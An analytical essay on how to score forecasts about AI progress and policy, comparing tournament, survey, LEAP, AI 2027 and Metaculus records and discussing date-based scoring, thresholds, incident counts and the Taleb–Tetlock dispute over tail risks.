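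Four surprises in the same direction could mean that the superforecasters' distributions were too narrow, or that they were centred on too slow a pace of progress. Either way, the superforecasters should have given more probability to faster progress. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four landing in the top 20.1% of correct distributions would be about 1 in 600. But they all depend on how quickly AI improves, and if that alone determined them, the chance would be about 1 in 5.

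An earlier set of forecasts had the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, and the results fell in the "far right tail" of their forecast distributions.

The tournament's forecasters made the opposite mistake on clean energy, where they overestimated progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. These errors are large, but without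 the forecasters' ranges we can't tell whether they had allowed for such disappointing results.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The best and worst groups of tournament participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which the Forecasting Research Institute found was not statistically significant. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute explains that many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that moved slowly. Someone who expects no change scores very well on such questions and is badly wrong only when something unusual happens, as it did in AI.

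The tournament asked for ranges on some questions about dates. Hadshar gives the typical answers on when an AI would first pass a demanding set of tests, including a two-hour Turing test in which it has to pass as human. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The AI experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. Although it spans 85 years, the superforecasters' range would still miss if the AI arrived in 2030, because 60 of those years lie after the median.

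### A survey that asked for ranges

Of these records, only the AI 2025 survey, the source of the 88% median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, reports how often people's ranges contained the actual outcome. Every question was optional, and respondents could add an 80% range to their forecasts (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Epoch AI published the share of valid ranges that contained each outcome.

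| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| OSWorld, tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |
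| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |

Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. The OSWorld percentage may be based on an earlier outcome of 66.3%, which Epoch AI revised to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

Of the 906 ranges, 702 (77%) contained the outcome, close to the 80% that respondents claimed. On the five benchmarks, the figure was 81%. These respondents did much better than most people do in experiments.

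The evidence is weaker than 906 independent ranges would be, because there were only seven outcomes and all the ranges for a question were scored against the same one. If all the respondents had given identical ranges, the standard error would be about 15 percentage points, so a true hit rate of 60% would be quite possible. Giving a range was also optional, and only 35% to 39% of those who answered each question gave a valid one. Those people may have been more careful than the rest.

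The results help separate forecasts that were off-centre from forecasts that were too narrow. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 7 points too high, but 87% of the ranges still included the actual score of 80.9%, so most respondents who were off-centre had allowed for that. The invented forecaster in the first section, who expected 88% with a standard deviation of 3 points, would have given an 80% range of about 84% to 92%. That range would have missed the outcome, as only about one in eight real respondents' ranges did.

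The FrontierMath forecasts show the reverse. Their median was almost exactly right, even though nearly a quarter of the ranges missed the outcome. The median was accurate partly because it combined forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 24%. The median of the earlier forecasts for the end of 2025 was so low that o3 had already beaten it by the end of 2024, as AI Digest points out. The median of the later forecasts was about 10% too high, according to Epoch AI. A group's median can therefore be accurate because its members' errors cancel out.

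A question such as "above 40% on FrontierMath?" would have resolved yes by 0.7 points, a smaller margin than the differences between testers. OpenAI measured o3's score at about 24%, while the highest figure from Epoch AI, whose tests decided the outcome, was about 18.7%.

The forecasts for Cybench and revenue were the clearest misses. The organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured a Cybench score of 45% for OpenAI's o1, so they had told respondents that the best score was 35%. Some respondents also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they could attract scrutiny.

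### Why the revenue forecasts were so low

Respondents expected the three companies' combined revenue to reach $16 billion, but it reached nearly twice that. Epoch AI thought that confusion between annualised revenue and revenue for the whole year was unlikely to be the main reason for the low forecasts. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year.

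Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which was too low. The survey gave the current total as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but the total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. A forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth from $4.7 billion, while the total actually grew about 4.8-fold from $6.4 billion.

| Source of the error | Too low by a factor of |
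|---|---|
| Starting figure ($4.7 billion instead of $6.4 billion) | 1.4 |
| Growth (3.4 times instead of 4.8 times) | 1.4 |
| Both together | 1.9 |

The two errors contributed about equally. Respondents couldn't have known exactly how fast revenue would grow, but an 80% range should have allowed for both that uncertainty and an out-of-date figure. About 42% of the ranges didn't reach $30.4 billion, so the revenue forecasts were too low and, for many people, the ranges were too narrow.

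A yes-or-no question could have hidden or exposed this, depending on the threshold. Suppose a respondent gave an 80% range from $10 billion to $25 billion, with a 10% chance of a result on either side. This person would give a 90% chance to "above $10 billion?" and get a Brier score of 0.01, but would give a 10% chance to "above $25 billion?" and get 0.81. The interval score is 69, with 15 from the width of the range and 54 because the outcome was $5.4 billion above it.

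The errors ran in both directions. People overestimated by a factor of about three how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, reviewed her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and her revenue forecast of $17 billion was too low. Her FrontierMath forecast was also too low, partly because she made it about a week before the o3 announcement.

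Some people forecast RE-Bench scores above the maximum possible, which is about 1.82. Epoch AI suspects that they never considered the limit. A yes-or-no question with a threshold of 1 would have hidden this error, because someone who expected a score of 2.0 would have confidently and correctly answered yes.

The survey's benchmark results don't show whether people who expected human-level AI sooner were better forecasters. Respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 forecast the five benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found that a difference at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

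### Forecasts that split the difference

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) as a three-year project that asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast probabilities and quantities. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered its second set of questions in August and September 2025.

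One question from that round asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, says in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution stands, a 60% forecast has a Brier score of 0.16 on the yes-or-no question, better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

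The forecast looks worse when judged by the date. If the experts thought a solution was equally likely in each year until it came, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 implies about a 6% chance in the first year. The apparent solution came in that year, 14 years before the deadline. A yes-or-no question with a distant deadline gives a forecast the same score whether the event happens almost immediately or just in time.

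Todd, a panel member, had given a 7% chance by December 2027, for which the Brier score would be 0.86. That is about half the 13% chance that the experts' 60% would imply for the same date if the risk were constant. But the gap between the experts' score of 0.16 and Todd's 0.86 comes mostly from their different deadlines. Todd also reports that the median answer in a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers put such a solution in about 2054, 28 years after the apparent one.

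In his article, Todd also scores his own LEAP forecasts. He was more optimistic about AI progress than most of the panel, but he still underestimated progress on the two benchmarks.

| Question | Todd's forecast | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours, range of about 5 to 9 | Past 3 hours by April 2026 |
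| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Range included the outcome | 5.7% |
| AI companies' revenue, end of 2026 | $225 billion | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time.

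The FrontierMath forecast shows how much a threshold can conceal. Someone whose distribution was centred on 32% would have given slightly more than a 50% chance that the score would be above 30% by the end of 2026, and it was. The margin was 64 points. Todd had expected FrontierMath to reach 97% in 2030, so his date was more than three years too late.

By Todd's count, three of five outcomes fell inside his ranges and two fell outside, both because his forecasts were much too slow. That is weak evidence of overprecision. If these were independent 80% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of the five about 26% of the time. Todd also scored some questions before they closed. In October he thought his revenue forecast might turn out too high, though still within his range.

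He gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the earlier trend, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. A distribution centred halfway has to be wide enough to cover both trends, because a narrow one puts most of its probability on results that neither trend predicts and will miss whichever trend holds. He also says that he treated each additional point on a benchmark as an equal step, although early in a benchmark's life a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

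Most LEAP forecasters did worse than Todd. They expected the METR time horizon to reach 3 hours at the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July. AI company leaders, by contrast, expected progress somewhat too soon. Todd suggests it would have been better to assume that whatever the leaders predicted for six months ahead would take six to 18 months.

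### How much the experts disagreed

Murphy and colleagues report that about half of the variation in LEAP experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between people. A curve that combines everyone's forecasts is therefore about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's curve.

If all the curves are bell-shaped and the truth is as likely to follow one expert's curve as another's, the combined curve's 80% range would contain the truth 80% of the time, while a typical expert's would contain it only about 54% of the time. People with different private information can disagree and all be calibrated, so disagreement on this scale doesn't prove that experts are overprecise. But forecasters who mostly rely on the same published benchmarks and company announcements have less reason to disagree this much, so each of them should probably widen their own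 range to account for the others' views.

The panel can also test its forecasters' uncertainty ranges before questions resolve, by asking the same questions again. LEAP first repeated a question in its eighth round, using one from its first round, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If people regularly move their forecasts outside the ranges they gave a year earlier, those ranges were probably too narrow.

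### Grading a scenario by its pace

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop until it became far more capable than people. The organisation's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measured how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means events were on schedule, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast.

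| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

Scored yes or no, the first two predictions failed and the revenue prediction succeeded. The two failures differed in size when measured by pace. The SWE-bench Verified score rose 2.5 points from 72%, instead of the predicted 13. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out and took about six months to reach $500 billion instead of about two, so it grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

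Overall, the organisation estimated a pace of about 65%, but the figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, with a median of 84%. The organisation preferred to average over categories, which gave averages from 58% to 66%, because it thinks the growth of computing power is less central than other measures of progress. Seven predictions about computing power aren't seven independent tests, so the weighting matters here for the same reason it does for related questions in Metaculus's tournaments.

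A mistake in the forecast can also change the estimate of pace. METR's 80% time horizon for coding advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the organisation's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory in its original graph, which contained an error.

By October 2026, the scenario in *AI 2027* looked closer to the truth. Todd calls it one of the most accurate forecasts, citing a later estimate by the AI Futures Project that progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. He also points out that the scenario had the largest AI company earning an annualised $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario therefore overestimated the overall speed of progress but underestimated revenue.

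Comparing the pace of events with a scenario's pace can show whether the scenario was too fast or too slow, but not whether its writers were overconfident, because they published one path rather than a range. Todd notes that *AI 2027* depicted the course of events its writers thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast. If events move at 75% of the scenario's pace, its writers may still have been as uncertain as they should have been.

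### Metaculus before the recent surge

Metaculus's earlier record is the only one here with scores for both yes-or-no questions and quantities. In 2023, Metaculus analysed its resolved questions about AI, 64 yes-or-no and 88 numerical, on topics from technical milestones to funding and legislation. The community prediction is the median of users' forecasts. The Metaculus prediction gives more weight to users with good track records, then pushes the result towards greater certainty.

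| Lower is better | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | CRPS, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No knowledge | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus concluded that forecasters did better on numerical questions, but its scores for numerical and yes-or-no questions aren't directly comparable. It rescales every numerical question's range to run from 0 to 1, which turns CRPS from a sum of Brier scores into an average. Many of the thresholds in that average are easy. If the outcome is in the middle of the range, for example, thresholds near the ends require almost no skill. A flat curve, which expresses no knowledge, averages about 0.167 if outcomes are spread evenly over the range, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% to a yes-or-no question.

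The bottom row gives a fairer comparison. The community was 17% better than no knowledge on yes-or-no questions and 44% better on numerical ones. That doesn't prove greater skill with numbers, because the size of the improvement also depends on the ranges that question writers chose, and a flat curve over a very wide range is easy to beat.

The Metaculus prediction beat the community prediction on yes-or-no questions but did worse on numerical ones, where its extra certainty seems to have hurt rather than helped. In the discussion below the analysis, a Metaculus researcher wrote that the community had been overconfident on its worst numerical AI questions, and that pushing the forecasts towards certainty made this worse. The log score penalised the Metaculus prediction for the same reason. The two predictions also weight forecasters differently, so the added certainty may not account for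 the whole difference.

The record was too short to show whether the yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated. A critic had called the community's performance close to chance, based on a smaller set of questions with a Brier score of 0.237. Metaculus replied with a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right. Even then, the community would have scored worse than 0.207 on the 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time. The simulation treats the questions as independent, and if they aren't, luck could explain even more of the result.

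An older record, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares AI experts' median dates for various milestones, such as playing poker well enough to win the World Series, with what happened. The experts were too early on six milestones and too late on six, which suggests that their dates were well centred. But medians alone can't show whether the experts were too sure of those dates.

### Which records can reveal overprecision

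| Record | What forecasters gave | Published evidence about width |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Probabilities, and 90% ranges for some dates | Probabilities of the outcomes, but no hit rate for ranges in the institute's summary |
| AI 2025 survey | A number and an optional 80% range | Hit rates on seven questions |
| LEAP | Probabilities and uncertain quantities | How much variation comes from each person's uncertainty |
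| Todd's LEAP forecasts | Numbers with ranges | Hits and misses on five questions |
| *AI 2027* | One path | None |
| Metaculus | Whole distributions | Average scores and a public calibration chart |

Metaculus has the most complete evidence, because its users submit full probability distributions and anyone can check their calibration on numerical AI questions on its website. The AI 2025 survey has the most direct evidence, but only for seven outcomes in a single year. For the other sources, either the organisers hold information that could be used to answer the question, or the forecasters never supplied it.

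Another small test is due at the end of December 2026. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 60% range (20th to 80th percentile) for each of four quantities.

| Quantity, end of 2026 | Median | 60% range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 1% to 7% |
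| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4 points | −10 to +8 points |

A calibrated forecaster would expect two or three of these ranges to contain the outcome, and about half the time two or fewer would. Cotra also gave AI about an 80% chance of mastering each of five tasks in 2026, such as solving the hardest Olympiad problem. The July result settled the Olympiad forecast, which has a Brier score of 0.04.

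## What can be done with policy and incident questions that have no natural margin?

The AI 2025 survey also asked four questions that were not based on an underlying number. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models could be in several areas, and respondents gave the probability that each of four of these ratings would rise by the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives the median forecasts and the answers.

| Risk | Rise in rating | Median forecast | Resolution | Brier score |
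|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None | None |

The persuasion question had no answer because OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks only three areas, which don't include persuasion. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company also stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk.

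In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected that the weapons question would also have no answer, because the new system covers biological and chemical risks but moves nuclear and radiological ones to a research list. But in July OpenAI decided to treat a new product, ChatGPT agent, as "high" in biology and chemistry, and the survey question eventually resolved yes.

OpenAI's threshold for "high" was that a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached this threshold, but treated the model as "high" as a precaution. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member as calling it "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without safeguards. The company made the same decision about GPT-5 the following month, with the same caveat.

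The treatment of this one question determines whether the median forecasts look good or bad.

| Weapons question | Questions scored | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, as the organisers decided | 3 | 0.26 |
| No answer, as they expected in May | 2 | 0.14 |
| No, if OpenAI had waited for definitive evidence | 3 | 0.12 |

The same forecasts are therefore either slightly worse than always saying 50% or much better.

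No number shows how close OpenAI came to the opposite decision. The company ran many biology tests, but its threshold is a judgment about what a novice could do with the model, not a test score. It also describes its test results as a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might bring out more ability. Earlier in the year it had written that its models were "on the cusp" of the threshold, but that phrase doesn't give a distance that could be used to score a forecast.

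Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much AI could help non-experts, and thinks a later model, GPT-5.2, seems to have met the threshold. The conclusion about forecasters may be right, but OpenAI's July decision is weak evidence for it. A company that acts on a 20% chance of danger will report "high" sooner than one that waits until it is 90% sure. Respondents therefore had to forecast both how capable the models would become and how cautious OpenAI would be, and the yes resolution doesn't show which of these they misjudged.

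The problem with the persuasion question is that it could be cancelled if OpenAI removed the category. If organisers leave cancelled questions out of the scoring, the best forecast is the probability of a yes given that the question isn't cancelled. Someone who expected a 30% chance of a "high" rating, a 30% chance that OpenAI would remove the category and a 40% chance of neither should have answered 30/70, or 43%. Cancellations could also distort the record if companies tend to drop categories in which their models are close to a threshold. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so, but its recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion. Organisers can avoid both problems by making removal one of the possible answers.

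### Asking when instead of whether

For a question with a deadline, the obvious substitute for a margin is the date of the event. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) resolved yes in August, nearly five months before its deadline. For GPT-6, Metaculus asked for a date. At one point, 16 forecasters had a combined median of 9 March 2027, with a range from 26 September 2026 to 15 December 2027. OpenAI had released GPT-6 models by November 2026, so the median was at least four months too late. A yes on "before 2028?" would not have revealed that error.

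Scoring forecasts of the date helps most when an event happens just before or after a deadline. Suppose the GPT-5 question had asked about an announcement by 31 July 2025, a week before the actual announcement on 7 August. One invented forecaster expected it on 1 July, with a standard deviation of 30 days, and so gave an 84% chance of yes. Another expected it on 1 September, with a standard deviation of 60 days, and gave 30%. The next table shows their scores on the yes-or-no question and their CRPS, in days, for the date.

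| | Announced 31 July | Announced 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, 1 July forecaster | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Brier score, 1 September forecaster | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| CRPS, 1 July forecaster | 18 days | 23 days |
| CRPS, 1 September forecaster | 21 days | 18 days |

A delay of one week turns the first forecaster's Brier score from excellent to terrible. If the forecasts are scored on the announcement date instead, the same delay adds 5 days to a score of 18 days. The ranking still changes, as it should, because the later announcement is closer to what the second forecaster expected, but neither score changes much.

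Many date questions are about events that haven't happened yet, and organisers need a way to score them. A standard method is to choose a checking date T in advance. If the event has happened by then, the forecaster gets the usual log score for the date, ln f(t). If it hasn't, the score is

ln(1 − F(T))

where F(T) is the probability that the forecaster gave to the event happening by T. This is still a proper score, because it treats "later than T" as one of the possible outcomes. CRPS can work in the same way by adding up Brier scores only for deadlines up to T.

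Suppose one forecaster expects an event in 12 months, with a standard deviation of 3 months, and another expects it in 24 months, with a standard deviation of 12. If nothing has happened, their log scores are:

| Months without the event | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| 18 | −3.8 | −0.4 |
| 21 | −6.6 | −0.5 |

The first forecaster may say that the event is still coming and that the forecast only put it too early. That may be true, but the score measures how implausible the original forecast has become before anyone knows whether the event will happen.

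If organisers ignore events that are still pending, the record will favour people who expect things to happen soon. Suppose many events are each equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten years, and a calibrated forecaster gives that distribution, with a median of five years. After three years, about 30% of the events have happened, at an average of 1.5 years. Anyone who looked only at those events would conclude that the forecaster's median was 3.5 years too late.

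A date can also mislead about how close a decision was. OpenAI announced its "high" rating for ChatGPT agent 167 days before the survey's deadline, which suggests the outcome wasn't close, but the company was unsure whether the model deserved the rating. The persuasion rating will never have a date unless OpenAI brings the category back.

### Several thresholds instead of one

Question writers can also ask about several steps towards the same event. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecaster's blog post, predicts that AI will be able to help experts develop novel biological weapons in late 2026 and novices in early 2028. Asking about each capability separately gives partial credit to someone who is right about the experts and wrong about the novices.

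The weapons question could have had two steps, first whether OpenAI would treat a model as "high", and then whether it would report definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI did the first but not the second.

| Invented forecaster | "Treated as high" | "Definitive evidence" | Brier score, first question only | Brier scores added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
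| Doubtful | 30% | 5% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Confident | 70% | 60% | 0.09 | 0.45 |

The confident forecaster looks far better on the single question, but the two forecasters are almost level when both questions are counted, because the confident one also expected evidence that OpenAI didn't have.

Tetlock used a related format in the tournaments he ran before the Good Judgment Project. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives examples such as whether a country's economic growth would accelerate, decelerate or stay about the same over the next five years. These answers have an order, so organisers could use the ranked probability score. But they would still have to define "about the same", and a tiny difference in growth can decide whether a result fits that definition.

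Companies can also change their risk levels while a question is open, as OpenAI did when it stopped separating low from medium risk. The levels also differ between companies, such as OpenAI's "high" and "critical" and Anthropic's CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, so a forecaster's scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable. Question writers should copy the definitions into the question and say what happens if a company changes them.

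### Votes, opinions and incidents

The margin of a vote on a law is often a poor measure of how uncertain the outcome was. The European Parliament passed the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, after the hard bargaining was over. The result had been much less certain in late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the most general AI models.

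A vote margin can misrepresent how close the outcome was. On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that discouraged states from regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the measure, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. A forecaster who had given the measure a 40% chance of surviving would look foolish if scored on the margin, though the measure had come much closer to surviving than the vote suggests. Politicians often join the winning side once they know the result, and leaders rarely hold votes that they expect to lose. Vote counts are a better measure of closeness when members vote freely and nobody knows the result in advance.

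Many policy forecasts concern how a law will work after it passes, when there is no vote to count. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, forecast that early implementation of the EU AI Act would be softer than people anticipated. It graded this "partial" because the European Commission was phasing in obligations and relying first on a voluntary code for general-purpose AI. But the Act already set staged dates and provided for such a code when it became law in August 2024. The Commission was following the original plan, so a reader could as easily call the prediction wrong.

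Questions about the dates in the law would have been better. Obligations for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine violators was due to begin a year later. A forecaster who expected softer treatment could have estimated how many months each would be delayed. Those dates wouldn't cover everything people mean by "softer", such as how strictly officials interpret the rules.

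Organisers can have a panel judge the outcome and ask people to forecast what share of the panel will give each answer. LEAP did this for the pace of AI progress, asking what percentage of its panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. The average expert's answer was 23%. This share has a margin, but it is easy to mistake for a probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress, that 90% of the panel will say so if it happens, and that 20% will say so even if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 20%, or about 38%, which is the best answer if organisers score with squared error. The Forecasting Research Institute's own report at first described the answers as probabilities, and the institute later corrected the wording.

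For accidents and misuse, the obvious number to use is a count. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 233 AI incidents in 2024, up 56% from about 149 in 2023, using a public collection of reports called the AI Incident Database. If incidents were independent and the true rate hadn't changed, two such counts would typically differ by about 20 by chance. The rise of about 84 is therefore too large to be luck, but it could reflect more reporting as well as more incidents.

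A count also depends on when someone checks it. The 2024 AI Index put the number of incidents in 2023 at 123, and the next year's report put it at 149, because editors can add older incidents to the database later. A question about whether 2023 would have more than 130 incidents would have resolved no using the first report and yes using the second. The question should name a database and the date on which to read the figure.

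A count also treats an embarrassing chatbot reply and a fatal accident as one incident each. Measuring losses in money or lives would distinguish them, but a few very large events can account for most of the total, and few people can forecast those.

### Taleb and Tetlock on harm without a ceiling

Taleb and Tetlock (2013) agreed in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* that most real risks don't have a yes-or-no payoff and that yes-or-no questions capture them poorly. They later disagreed about what follows from this.

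Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the expected harm from outcomes above a threshold K as

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx

where P(x) is the probability that the harm exceeds x, and the integral runs from K upwards. The first term is the approximation that Taleb had already criticised. The second is the harm it leaves out, which can be the larger of the two when extreme events are common enough.

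The probability and the harm can even move in opposite directions. Taleb gives an example using a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve in which most values are small and a few are very large. Applied to an invented AI incident with an average loss of $100 million, his formulas give these results for increasing uncertainty:

| Uncertainty (standard deviation of the logarithm) | Chance of a loss above $100 million | Expected loss from such cases |
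|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | $60 million |
| 1 | 31% | $69 million |
| 2 | 16% | $84 million |

A skilled forecaster would be right to lower the probability from 40% to 16%, but an insurer would be wrong to take that as good news. Taleb gives the real example of Morgan Stanley, which set up trades in 2007 to protect itself from a "collapse" in American housing. The trades would gain from a mild fall in the market and lose heavily from a severe one. The bank was right about the collapse, but it lost money because the fall was severe.

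Taleb and colleagues also show that a small error in a probability can become a huge error in the size of the corresponding event. For fat-tailed quantities, the size exceeded with probability p is proportional to p^(−1/α), where a lower α means fatter tails. If α is 0.5, halving the probability quadruples the size. They say α is well below 1 for pandemics and wars, which makes the average in such a model infinite. The world's population limits the real average, but that average still depends mostly on the few largest events.

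In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply to an earlier version of this criticism, which had called superforecasting a "masquerade". They say their tournaments were never meant to estimate extreme risks. The US intelligence agencies that paid for them wanted better probabilities on questions that would resolve soon. They argue that dismissing this work because it can't predict catastrophes is like dismissing a way to improve eyesight by 30% because people still can't see predators miles away.

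They mainly argue that anyone who wants to prevent disasters has to decide which warnings to take seriously, and that better forecasters make fewer mistakes at any level of caution. They illustrate this with hypothetical curves based roughly on their tournament data.

| Share of real threats caught | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
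| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

A policymaker who follows Taleb's advice would choose the bottom row and accept many false alarms. In that row, superforecasters' advantage almost disappears. Tetlock and colleagues admit that the benefit of their methods should fall towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly. They add that estimating deaths in a war between America and China would require full probability distributions and a scoring rule such as the log score.

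Taleb and colleagues still deny that the two approaches are complementary when extreme events dominate, and say the 2013 paper meant the opposite. They also ask whether improving an estimate of the risk of conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change anything. Tetlock and colleagues had used a larger change as their example, a president whose estimate of the chance of a 2020 pandemic rose from 1% to 10% after intelligence briefings in late 2019.

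Tetlock and colleagues also challenged Taleb to publish the results of his investment strategies. Taleb and colleagues replied that one trading record proves nothing about mathematics, and asked why superforecasters aren't rich if their forecasts are so useful. Neither challenge bears on whether skill at yes-or-no questions carries over to forecasting rare, very large harms.

Taleb is right that skill at yes-or-no forecasting isn't enough to estimate expected harm, but his claim that good probabilities provide "no information" about it is too strong. If two forecasters agree on the shape of the tail and one correctly gives twice the probability of crossing a threshold K, that forecaster's expected harm above K is also twice as large. The probability misleads only when the shape is uncertain or changing, as in the lognormal example. For AI, the shape is very uncertain because there have been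 too few large incidents to estimate the tail exponent α.

Asking about several thresholds helps, but it can still miss much of the expected harm. Taleb's formula shows that expected harm is an area under a curve of yes-or-no probabilities, so correct probabilities at every threshold would be enough, but any real list of questions has a highest threshold. Suppose that losses from an incident start at $1 million and follow the distribution behind the "80/20" rule, with α of about 1.16. If the highest threshold were $100 million, the chance of a larger loss would be only 0.5%, yet the part of the curve above that point would account for about 41% of the expected loss. With an α of 1.5, it would account for about 7%.

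Forecasting skill is hardest to check on the rarest thresholds. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes Taleb and Tetlock as saying that nobody had worked out how to design a tournament for probabilities below 1%. By the rule given earlier for the Brier score, it would take about 1,960 independent questions for the expected gap in score between someone who says 0.1% and someone who correctly says 1% to reach two standard errors. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes forecasting tournaments as "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts about human extinction, because feedback is slow and good early indicators are hard to find.

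### The case against margins, and rules that would answer it

Margins also appeal to people who make bad forecasts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock's study of political experts, those whose predictions had failed often said they had been almost right, or right about everything except the timing. A yes-or-no resolution stops these arguments. In Edge's *How to Win at Forecasting*, Tetlock says that pundits are often more interested in supporting their audience's prejudices than in being accurate. Such pundits would welcome a second way to score a failed forecast.

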